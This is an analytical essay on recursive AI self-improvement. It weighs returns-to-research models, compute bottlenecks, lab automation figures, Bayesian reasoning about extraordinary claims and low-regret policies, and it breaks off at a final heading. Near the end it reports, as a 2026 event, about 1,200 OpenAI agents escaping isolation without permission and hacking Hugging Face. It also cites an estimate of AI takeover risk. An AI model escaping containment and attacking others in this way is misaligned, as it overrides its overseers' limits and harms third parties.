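Chan and colleagues' central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. When A doubles, the extra effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^1.40, or about 2.64, while the increased difficulty divides it by 2^1.01, or about 2.01. The net result is a pace 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling in 4.5 months:

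| Doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months taken | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The nine doublings take about 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese account of the paper, describes this as making a year's progress, at today's pace, in about five weeks. If the doublings continued forever, they would take 19 months in total, but Chan and colleagues treat infinite progress in finite time as the point where the model breaks down.

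AI progress can feed on itself even if research gets harder, as Sevilla argued against Thorstad. To keep the pace steady, each doubling of A needs about 65% more effort than the last (2^(1/r) is about 1.65), but each doubling also doubles the automated workforce.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17. A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas economists usually expect some of the extra researchers to duplicate each other's work.

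### Where the values come from

Chan and colleagues drew on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), they measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by counting published papers, and compared it with estimates of how much more efficient the software had become. According to 董, the central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite for three subfields of AI run from about 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold, but Li and colleagues report a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09 for one of them.

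To illustrate what such an interval implies, Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to it, which gave a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, there is still a 15% chance that the model reaches infinity more than five years after full automation, because r might be only slightly above 1. They warn that this checks the arithmetic, not the interval itself.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledged weaknesses in their data. Counting only papers on language misses some of the research effort, because language models use residual connections, a technique that owes a great deal to work in computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress, not a year-by-year record, so they had to make strong assumptions about how steady progress had been.

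A second method measures effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year in natural logarithms (roughly a tripling), computing power by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for the rest, effort grew by about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. This method leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it might push r back above 1. The data aren't enough to say firmly whether r is above or below 1.

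The model itself may also be unsuitable, because economists designed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Here it is applied to a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude in a few years. GovAI points out that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. No one has observed research in any field under those conditions.

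Chan and colleagues acknowledge much of this. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*, they call the evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, and do not claim that an explosion is inevitable or has already happened.

### What AI was doing in the laboratories in 2026

*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. These figures show that AI contributes to building AI, but they are weak evidence of how fast AI is progressing. Writing code is only one stage of research, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code had become the bottleneck.

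Anthropic's estimate for research as a whole is more relevant. The company put the share of its AI research and development that Claude completed with only high-level supervision at 26% in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. This figure is based on company data and on ratings by Anthropic's own models of how far Claude had led each piece of work. The models might rate one another's work too highly. A constant bias would affect the level more than the rise, but newer models may describe their own work more persuasively, which would exaggerate the rise too.

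Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it implies a fairly modest speed-up. If that share of the work took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, AI also helps people with the rest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

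OpenAI measured how much its researchers used agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. By mid-August 2026, its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher, according to Li and colleagues. Running time measures activity, so an agent that spends all day on a hopeless idea adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI noted that growth in computing power made the figures harder to interpret, and that people still had to direct the work. The company also reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

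METR, an outside group that runs its own tests, reported in November 2026 that the time horizons of public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and were doubling about every 3.6 months. These results are good evidence that AI is becoming more capable of doing research, but they don't show why, since companies were also spending far more on computing power.

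METR's study of Anthropic, also from autumn 2026, came closest to measuring the feedback loop itself. Its researchers used the company's internal index of AI ability and found that progress had accelerated in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. An advantage of this study is that the researchers measured the rate of progress and then investigated what had raised it, whereas the other figures only show that AI was doing a lot of work.

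The guess about 80% is much less well supported than the finding that progress accelerated. Even with training compute ruled out, the acceleration could also have come from other sources, such as more experiments, more staff or an unusually productive new method. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because the index and much of the data are private. The study is nevertheless the best evidence so far that AI assistance has noticeably sped up progress. An intelligence explosion would also require that faster progress to produce a still larger boost.

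### Compute and other bottlenecks

A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow, but it can't copy the computers they need to test their ideas. If the number of experiments is fixed, a million researchers may achieve little more than a thousand would. This is the most serious objection to the estimates of r, because the papers that produced them were written when computing power was also growing quickly.

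Ho and Whitfill estimated that a 1% increase in computing power raises research effort by about two-thirds of 1%, while a 1% increase in labour raises it by only about one-third of 1%. If AI multiplies the labour while computing power stays fixed, r must therefore be divided by three. The central estimate then falls from 1.39 to 0.46, and the highest of the central estimates falls from 1.9 to about 0.63. On these assumptions, an explosion would need an uncorrected r above 3.

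The bottleneck would be tighter still if computing power and labour were harder to exchange for one another. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, by Tom Davidson, uses a standard formula for combining two inputs:

research output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour, K is computing power, and both start at 1. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so no amount of extra labour alone can raise output past a ceiling. That ceiling is (½)^(1/ρ) times the starting output, which is 4 times when ρ = −0.5, 32 times when ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 times when ρ = −0.1. Small differences in ρ therefore determine whether the bottleneck would stop an explosion almost at once or hardly matter for the first few years.

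A commenter in the discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* pointed out that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this fairly convincing, and took it to mean that ρ is probably closer to zero than −0.2. But he thought the argument was weaker if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models. Such experiments need more computing power every year, so a laboratory can own far more than before and still be able to run only a few.

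Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tested both possibilities on data from four AI companies. They found that labour could substitute for computing power when they measured computing power in the ordinary way. But once they accounted for the growing size of frontier models, the two were complements, so a shortage of one limited the value of the other. If the second result is right, they argued, an explosion from software alone would require ideas to become easier to find as research advances, which they considered fairly implausible.

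One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to train a given model, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of that size. Both inputs double, so the condition for an explosion is again r above 1. This reply works well if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, but fails if they have to run every test on a model as large as the latest one. Whitfill and Wu's two results differ on this same question.

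Chan and colleagues also discuss constraints other than computing power, including a shortage of training data, tasks that are hard to automate, and the months it takes to train a frontier model regardless of how many researchers are available. Li and colleagues proved that any fixed delay before new software joins the research prevents the model above from reaching infinity in finite time, which agrees with Ord's result on generation times. With a three-month delay, growth would still be very fast, because the total number of doublings would itself double about every six months.

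According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic thought it unlikely that a shortage of energy or chips would flatten the trend, because it had seen no flattening so far. That is a weak reason, since an S-shaped curve also shows no flattening in its early part.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion was not imminent, and estimated that the feedback loop was five to ten times too weak to cause one. He observed that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of the research process. He also argued that each gain in ability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, and that sustaining faster progress would take exponentially more money and computing power.

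An explosion requires r × ε to exceed 1, where ε is the effect of better AI on research capacity. On one reading, Naam's estimate puts the product at only 0.1 to 0.2. An improvement of 10% would then lead to a further 1% or 2%, followed by ever smaller gains. The total would be between 11% and 12.5%, which is useful to a laboratory but far from an explosion.

Naam may well be right about 2026, since Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. But ε depends on how much of the work still needs people, and it should rise as people do less of it. The same r of 1.39 is compatible with a weak loop today and an explosion after full automation. Naam's estimate is therefore strong evidence that an explosion had not begun, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI took over the remaining tasks. His opponents have to show that AI can take over those tasks. Stan reports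 that some extrapolations have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028, but Chan and colleagues call these tentative.

Naam also said there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. METR's study of Anthropic has since provided one, but it covers a single company and relies on a private index.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accepted that AI progress had accelerated, but found that each additional unit of progress required more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of self-improving AI and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

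Their evidence counts against anyone who assumes that AI research is exempt from diminishing returns. It is less damaging to Chan and colleagues, whose β of 1.01 already implies that each doubling in software quality requires 65% more effort. The disagreement is about whether the required effort grows faster than the supply of automated effort, so a doubling would have to require more than 100% extra effort to rule out an explosion in Chan and colleagues' model. The unit of progress also matters, because the effort needed to gain another ten points on a benchmark can't be compared directly with the effort needed to double efficiency again.

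### "Sixty years without empirical validation"

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of the phenomenon Good described. The paper is dated 30 November 2025, so there is now a year of later data to compare the claim with.

Part of the claim still holds, since no AI system has gone on improving itself without human help over many generations. Anthropic said in 2026 that it did not have a system that could design and develop its successor by itself. But El Louadi also endorsed the view that people control what matters "at every stage" of AI development. That view is much harder to defend now that Anthropic estimates that Claude leads a quarter of its research. People still choose the goals and supervise the work, but they no longer specify every step.

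El Louadi offered two graphs as evidence that AI was not accelerating its own progress. The first shows a smooth line with no upward bend between 2012 and 2025. El Louadi used a fixed formula to predict performance from the growth in computing power, and the line shows those predictions rather than measured performance. Better software could not bend such a line upward, even if AI had invented all of it, so the line's smoothness is no evidence about self-improvement.

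The second graph compares growing research investment with annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but scores can't exceed 100%, so a model that already gets most answers right has few points left to gain. Models progressed rapidly over the following year on METR's tasks, which can be made longer as models improve.

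The sixty years without an intelligence explosion also provide little evidence for or against Good's argument. The argument starts with a machine that outdoes people at designing machines, and no such machine existed in that time. Someone who accepts the argument and someone who rejects it would therefore both have expected no explosion before 2025. The period since AI began to do a substantial share of research is a much better test, but it had lasted only months by the end of 2026.

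### Why early acceleration is hard to detect

Li and colleagues worked out how long it could take to settle the question by watching whether progress speeds up. In their version of the model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies AI ability by the same factor. An observer has to decide whether the improvements are arriving at a steady average rate or a rising one.

If each improvement doubles ability, then with Chan and colleagues' central values the second improvement takes 24% less time than the first on average. But waiting times in this model are random, and their typical variation is as large as their average, so a wait that averages four months could easily last one month or eight. A couple of quick breakthroughs or a single slow one is therefore poor evidence about whether progress is accelerating.

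They calculated how many improvements the observer needs to see to keep the chance of either mistake at 5% or less:

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left before the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

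If progress comes in many small steps, an observer can recognise the acceleration with most of the time left. But if each step is a doubling, the nine improvements needed to recognise it take about as long as the whole tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues describe.

A real observer would do worse than the one in the calculation, who sees every improvement as it happens, knows the original rate exactly, and knows how strong the acceleration would be if it were there. Li and colleagues suggest that not knowing the original rate would increase the number of improvements needed by about 59%, though they have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations would be enough to detect it reliably. In reality, outsiders see model releases and company announcements, which bundle many improvements together and come out late.

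The months in the table depend on borrowed values and are not forecasts. The result applies only to an observer who relies on the timing of improvements. Someone with access to a laboratory could directly measure how much research AI systems do, how much they speed it up, and how much of the gain carries over to the next model.

### Measurements that would separate the positions

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing data, and would now learn more from experiments. Some of the experiments in the table below are theirs, and the others follow from the disagreements above.

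| Measurement | Result that favours an explosion | Result that counts against one |
|---|---|---|
| Give similar research teams different computing budgets at random | Teams with small budgets make nearly as much progress | Progress falls roughly in line with the budget |
| Take algorithms discovered in small experiments and try them on very large models | Most of the gains carry over | Most of the gains disappear |
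| Change algorithms and training data separately | Better algorithms explain most software progress | Better data explains most of it |
| Assign research projects at random to teams with and without the latest AI, and repeat for each new model | The speed-up grows from one model to the next | The speed-up levels off |
| Track software efficiency while accounting for staff and computing power | Its growth rate rises as AI does more of the work | Its growth rate stays flat or falls |

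The first two would help most to settle the argument about bottlenecks. If small teams with small budgets keep finding algorithms that work at full scale, the correction that cuts r to a third is too large. If they don't, adding millions of AI researchers without adding computers would have much less effect than Chan and colleagues expect.

The last measurement needs information that only the companies have. GovAI lists several things the companies could report, including how much of their research AI does, how fast AI is progressing and how they divide their research spending. Shared definitions would help, since nobody can currently compare Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays.

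These experiments have limits. Testing an algorithm at full scale requires the computing power to train a frontier model, which few organisations can afford, and Ho and Whitfill accept that good data could still be used in a bad model. A reader of their article doubted that the experiments were feasible and suggested studying what stops AI from doing the remaining research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty learning continually from experience. Such a study would not measure r, but it would help to show whether the weak loop that Naam describes is likely to stay weak.

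## How much evidence should be required before acting on the claims?

Researchers have not yet run most of these experiments, and governments and companies have to decide what to do in the meantime. How much evidence they need depends on the decision. A claim can deserve study long before anyone has good reason to believe it. Precautions that require almost no money or effort need much less evidence than those that would hold back a whole industry. People who disagree about the burden of proof are often thinking of different decisions.

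### Studying, believing and acting

A claim is worth studying if it is clear enough to investigate and the answer could change what people do. This standard can be low because research costs less than most policies and researchers can stop if it leads nowhere. Believing a claim, or thinking it more likely true than not, requires evidence that favours it over the alternatives.

Action can require less evidence than belief, or more. People insure houses that they are almost sure will not burn down. A surgeon who thinks a patient probably has a tumour still waits for the biopsy before removing an organ. In both cases the sensible rule is to compare the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) with what is at stake. A policy aimed at an intelligence explosion is worth adopting if

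odds of an explosion > net cost if there is none / net benefit if there is one

If a policy would waste $1 billion without an intelligence explosion and save $100 billion with one, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of an explosion is above about 1%.

Thorstad and Chan's group may disagree less than they seem to. Thorstad doubts that very fast growth would last. A reader could share that doubt and still accept the argument in Chan and colleagues' GovAI paper that the high stakes warrant "serious further attention" despite the uncertainty, because that argument concerns what to study and prepare for rather than what to believe.

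### What makes a claim extraordinary?

Sceptics like to quote a slogan that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities, gives it an exact meaning:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The posterior odds, which they should give it afterwards, are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An extraordinary claim has very low prior odds, so only a very large ratio can make it probable. On this reading, the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is correct, but it doesn't help decide which claims are extraordinary.

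Suppose a historian of technology gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to the claim that AI will make AI research ten times faster within a decade, and an AI researcher gives it 1 in 5. Both then read METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, and they agree that this finding was five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| | Prior chance | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior chance |
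|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historian | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |
| AI researcher | 20% | 1 to 4 | 5 to 4 | 56% |

The researcher now believes the claim and the historian still dismisses it, although they agree about the evidence and both did the arithmetic correctly. The historian would need five independent findings of this strength to think the claim more likely than not. Five reports from the same few companies would count for less, because they are hardly independent.

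The difference comes from the cases with which each of them compares the claim. The historian has in mind earlier predictions of runaway progress, most of which look foolish now. One was by the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal output. As Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*, Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Other comparisons suggest other starting points:

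| Comparison class | Past cases | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of runaway progress | Adams and von Foerster were wrong | Very unlikely |
| Technologies that help to improve themselves | Better chips run better chip-design tools, and progress was rapid but did not explode | Unlikely |
| Jumps in the growth rate of the world economy | Farming and industry, two in roughly 10,000 years | About 2% a century |
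| Research fields whose workforce grew a hundredfold within a few years | None | No guidance |

Chan and colleagues argue that chips are a poor comparison because people still did most of the work to improve them. They calculate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated workforce a hundredfold in months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. This is a good reason to put less weight on the older cases, but it leaves forecasters with no close precedent and more reliant on models.

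Some comparison classes are better than others, even though nobody can prove that one is right. A class is more informative if its members share the mechanism in question, and coal output had little to do with machines that do research. Someone who hedges by giving the historian's and the researcher's starting points equal weight begins at about 10% and ends at about 36%. To stay near 0.5%, the historian has to be almost certain of having picked the right class, which is itself a strong claim.

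Some of the dispute is about the likelihood ratio instead. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, describes people who said that METR's report made them feel physically ill and others who doubted it, partly because Anthropic had redacted so much of the data. Some doubters attributed the company's progress to spending on computing power. If that spending would have doubled the pace anyway, the ratio is close to 1 and neither the historian nor the researcher should change their estimate.

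In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepted the finding but changed his forecasts only slightly, because he had already expected something like it. That is reasonable, since anyone who raised their estimate when the companies reported a speed-up should not count the same speed-up again in full when METR confirms it.

### Disagreements about history

Fisher and Severini argue that this sort of disagreement occurs throughout the debate about advanced AI. They divide participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", and then divide each camp into strong and weak positions. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is probable. Weak skeptics dispute the rate of progress or the model behind it, whereas strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology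 over the long term.

According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, even if only by assumption. Can people build a non-biological intelligence, and would they recognise it? Over what time span is it sensible to predict technology? Will innovations come faster or slower than the bottlenecks that hold them back? They think no scientific proof can answer these questions, so the debate needs historians, philosophers and political theorists as well as engineers.

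Their best example is the long quarrel between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Modis's research on complexity supplied much of the data in *The Singularity Is Near*, so they were largely looking at the same record. Kurzweil sees a series of S-curves that together make an exponential, while Modis thinks the whole record is the middle of one large S-curve. Modis has also made forecasts that missed. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and got a ceiling of about 72% of the population, though he called the forecast notional. In the United States the figure is now about 92%. An S-curve is the right type of curve for a percentage, which can't grow indefinitely, but choosing it did not tell him where the ceiling was.

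Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument, since they have to show that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that history keeps to its long-run pattern and that technology will go on growing exponentially. This fairly describes what Kurzweil has to show, but Good has to show much less. An explosion caused by machines that do research would break with the long-run pattern, so its advocates don't have to show that the pattern will continue.

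Fisher and Severini are also too pessimistic about evidence, at least for AI research. The race they describe between innovations and bottlenecks has the same structure as the returns ratio r, and researchers know which experiments would improve their estimates of r. Sceptics need evidence for their claims too. A strong sceptic who thinks that nobody can forecast long-term technology has no basis for saying that an explosion is unlikely.

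### Is a small chance enough?

Because the probability is so hard to settle, some argue that the stakes are high enough to make its exact value unimportant. Chalmers made a mild version of this argument when he said that even a small chance of a singularity made it worth studying. The stronger version multiplies the chance of a disaster by its size. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 8.3 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Few other causes look as important by this measure.

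The multiplication is sound, but it leaves out how much a policy would reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 1% and a programme costing $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it. The programme would save 830,000 lives on average, at about $1,200 each. If it removed only a millionth of the risk, each life would cost about $12 million. For most proposals, nobody knows which figure is closer, and this uncertainty is often greater than the disagreement about the risk itself.

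A more basic objection is that a tiny probability can justify any action if the stakes are large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a million lives in return. When you refuse, he raises the offer to a trillion lives. If only the product of probability and stakes matters, he can always name a number large enough to justify handing over the wallet.

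Vast stakes also appear on both sides of the question. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so someone could use the same multiplication to argue that any delay is intolerable. Choosing between the two arguments requires evidence about which disaster is more likely and which policy would do more to prevent it.

The Pascal's mugging objection works against someone who relies on enormous stakes to make up for a tiny probability. It has little force against the people now asking for action, because they think the probability is considerable. In the lectures reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He may be wrong, but critics would need to dispute his estimate to show it.

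### Nordmann's "if and then"

Studying imaginary machines also leaves ethicists less time to study real ones. Nordmann raised this objection in *If and Then* (2007) to work on the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement, before he turned to the singularity. He called ethical concern a scarce resource and complained that philosophers were squandering it on incredible futures.

He blamed the waste on the misleading grammar of "if-and-then" arguments, which start with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that needs attention now. One of his examples was that if machines come to act more independently, we need to change the criminal law to hold them responsible. This presents the need to change the law as current, even though the machines are still hypothetical.

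It is a mistake to treat the chance of a consequence under some condition as its overall chance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI fully automates its own research within five years, and a 50% chance of a serious crisis if it does. The chance of a crisis by this route is 5%, but someone who ignores the condition will plan as though it were 50%.

Nordmann also accused Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that to assume human-level AI is impossible or thousands of years away is "at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption", and that it was therefore important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann read this as inferring equal probability from uncertainty, which would be a mistake. But Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, which does not require equal odds.

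Nordmann contrasted all this with global warming, where people first confirmed that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody asked ethicists to plan for life under water. Chan and colleagues do much of what he asks by spending a large part of their paper on whether the "if" is likely to come true. They slip only in their last sentence, which begins "Once an intelligence explosion begins" and so treats the "if" as settled.

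The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of our most important ethical projects. In her view, whether a scenario is speculative is beside the point, and ethicists should work on whatever would do the most good. That may include preparing for something unlikely if the harm would be severe enough. Roache also noticed that Nordmann named no source for one of his most striking examples, the argument that anyone who doubts that research can soon defeat ageing is complicit in murder.

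Roache is right that a low probability doesn't justify dismissing a subject. But ethicists can't work out what would do the most good without some idea of how likely the scenarios are, and Nordmann complained that they had none. Other defenders of speculation make more modest claims for it. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation as a way to raise questions that might otherwise go unvoiced. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn that if institutions judge all bioethics by its practical impact, they may wrongly restrict the speculative kind.

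An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School suggests, as a compromise, that the more an inquiry depends on guesses about a technology, the more it should stick to theory and avoid practical recommendations. This reflects the difference between studying a claim and acting on it, but is too strict as a general rule. Chan and colleagues point out that legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so a government that waits until no guesswork remains may not have time to build them.

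Events have also weakened Nordmann's case as it applies to AI. In 2007, AI systems breaking out of a test environment was a good example of an incredible future. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anyone who had studied how to contain such systems in the meantime was working on a real problem before it occurred.

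### Taking the possibility seriously without expecting it

Researchers can study self-improving AI closely while doubting most forecasts about it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they announced a new research organisation, STABL, in November. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think slow change in people and organisations will limit how fast it transforms society.

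Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to overcome all obstacles, and defenders of the status quo, who want technology to fit existing institutions. On medicine, a determinist might say that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, while a defender of the status quo might say that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials will still take years, but they ask how to make drug testing faster.

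They say they take recursive self-improvement seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it. When two models make different predictions, a test can show which is better. They expect AI to do much worse on open-ended research than on tasks with checkable answers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes their group's first test. The group gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of one budget unspent.

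Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the group plans to repeat the test with newer models, so readers can then see whether the gap closes.

The argument that institutions adopt AI slowly is stronger for the benefits of AI than for its dangers. A hospital has to adopt a new drug before patients benefit, but nobody had to adopt OpenAI's agents before they attacked Hugging Face. Slow adoption would also do little to stop a feedback loop inside a laboratory, where the company is the first to use its own systems.

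### Policies for people who disagree

The historian and the AI researcher can still agree on some policies. Suppose a rule requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does would cause 1 unit of harm if there is no explosion and bring a net benefit of 1,000 units if there is one. The rule is worthwhile if the odds of an explosion are better than 1 to 1,000, so even the historian, who puts them at 5 to 999, should support it. Suppose a long pause in AI development would cause 500 units of harm without an explosion and bring the same net benefit with one. The pause is worthwhile only if the odds are better than 1 to 2, a chance of about 33%, so only the researcher should support it. These numbers are invented, but real proposals also differ in how likely an explosion must be to justify them.

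| Policy | What it is worth without an explosion | Does an explosion have to be likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting on the automation of AI research | Better information about AI progress and accidents | No |
| Better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks | Protection from ordinary threats | No |
| Emergency plans, and tools to verify a future agreement | Not much, but they are fairly cheap | No |
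| A speed limit on gains in AI ability | A loss, if it delays useful AI | Yes, unless other dangers justify it |
| An international pause in frontier research | A larger loss of the same kind | Yes, unless other dangers justify it |

Several groups have looked for policies that belong in the upper rows. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, require every measure to be cheap or clearly useful even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. They also rule out measures that put more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could easily misuse. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes options that should perform well across many possible courses of AI development. OpenAI says in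 *Research acceleration* (2026) that laboratories should have to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement.

Whether a policy is "low-regret" is partly a matter of opinion. Fist and colleagues want, among other things, to extend America's lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. Fisher and Severini warn that people who believe advanced AI is inevitable feel great pressure to build it first, and a policy of staying ahead could add to that pressure.

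Beyond preparation, Christiano thinks AI companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to slow down more sharply later. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the report *AI 2040: Plan A* by Kokotajlo's group calls for the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years. These proposals might save everyone if their proponents are right about the danger, but if they are wrong, patients would wait longer for treatments that AI could have helped to find. *Iron Makes Iron* supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development, but warns that fear of self-improvement could lead governments to ban progress in fields such as biomedicine.

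Governments can avoid some of this dilemma by preparing a costly policy now and using it only if the evidence gets stronger. Chan and colleagues recommend this, and Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* also favours preparing now in case slowing down becomes necessary. The trigger is hard to choose. Outsiders may recognise an acceleration only when most of it is over, so a government that waits to see one could act too late. The share of research that AI completes without close supervision would give an earlier warning, but also more false alarms, because that share could rise a lot without causing an explosion.

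## Why do more researchers take the idea seriously now?

In 2009, some members of the AAAI panel wanted to tell the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. In September 2026, one of the panel's two chairs co-wrote a paper urging governments to prepare for one. Other researchers have moved in the same direction, but surveys suggest that they mainly changed their minds about how soon machines will match people. Their opinion of what would happen after that hardly changed, at least until 2023.

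### Two journal issues, a Springer volume and a bestseller

The symposium on Chalmers's paper grew out of a plenary talk on the singularity that Chalmers gave at a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010. At a party afterwards, Awret and Chalmers agreed that the topic would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (Awret 2012, *Introduction*). They wanted commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, biologists, futurists and science-fiction writers, and received enough to fill two issues.

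The contributors included well-known academics, but not all of them discussed an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set the singularity aside and disputed Chalmers's view of consciousness. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that gains in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the ability to design machines. The physicist Frank Tipler thought the laws of nature made an explosion inevitable, because only a vast intelligence could keep disorder in check as the universe contracts. The journal had made the subject respectable to debate without endorsing it.

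*Singularity Hypotheses*, a 441-page collection by Eden and colleagues, came out with Springer, a major scientific publisher, so researchers who wanted to cite the debate no longer had to cite an e-mail list. Its contributors included a computational biologist and a neuroscientist as well as philosophers and AI researchers, and it printed replies to individual chapters.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached far more people than either. Oxford University Press published it in 2014, it became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it. Critics also took it seriously. Fisher and Severini acknowledge that Bostrom relied on surveys of experts rather than treating exponential growth as beyond doubt, as some later writers did.

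Fisher and Severini are less impressed by the surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts when human-level AI would arrive and whether superintelligence would follow. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of those invited replied, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. People who think the question is silly are also less likely to answer it, a problem that Müller and Bostrom acknowledged.

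### Selman's account of the change

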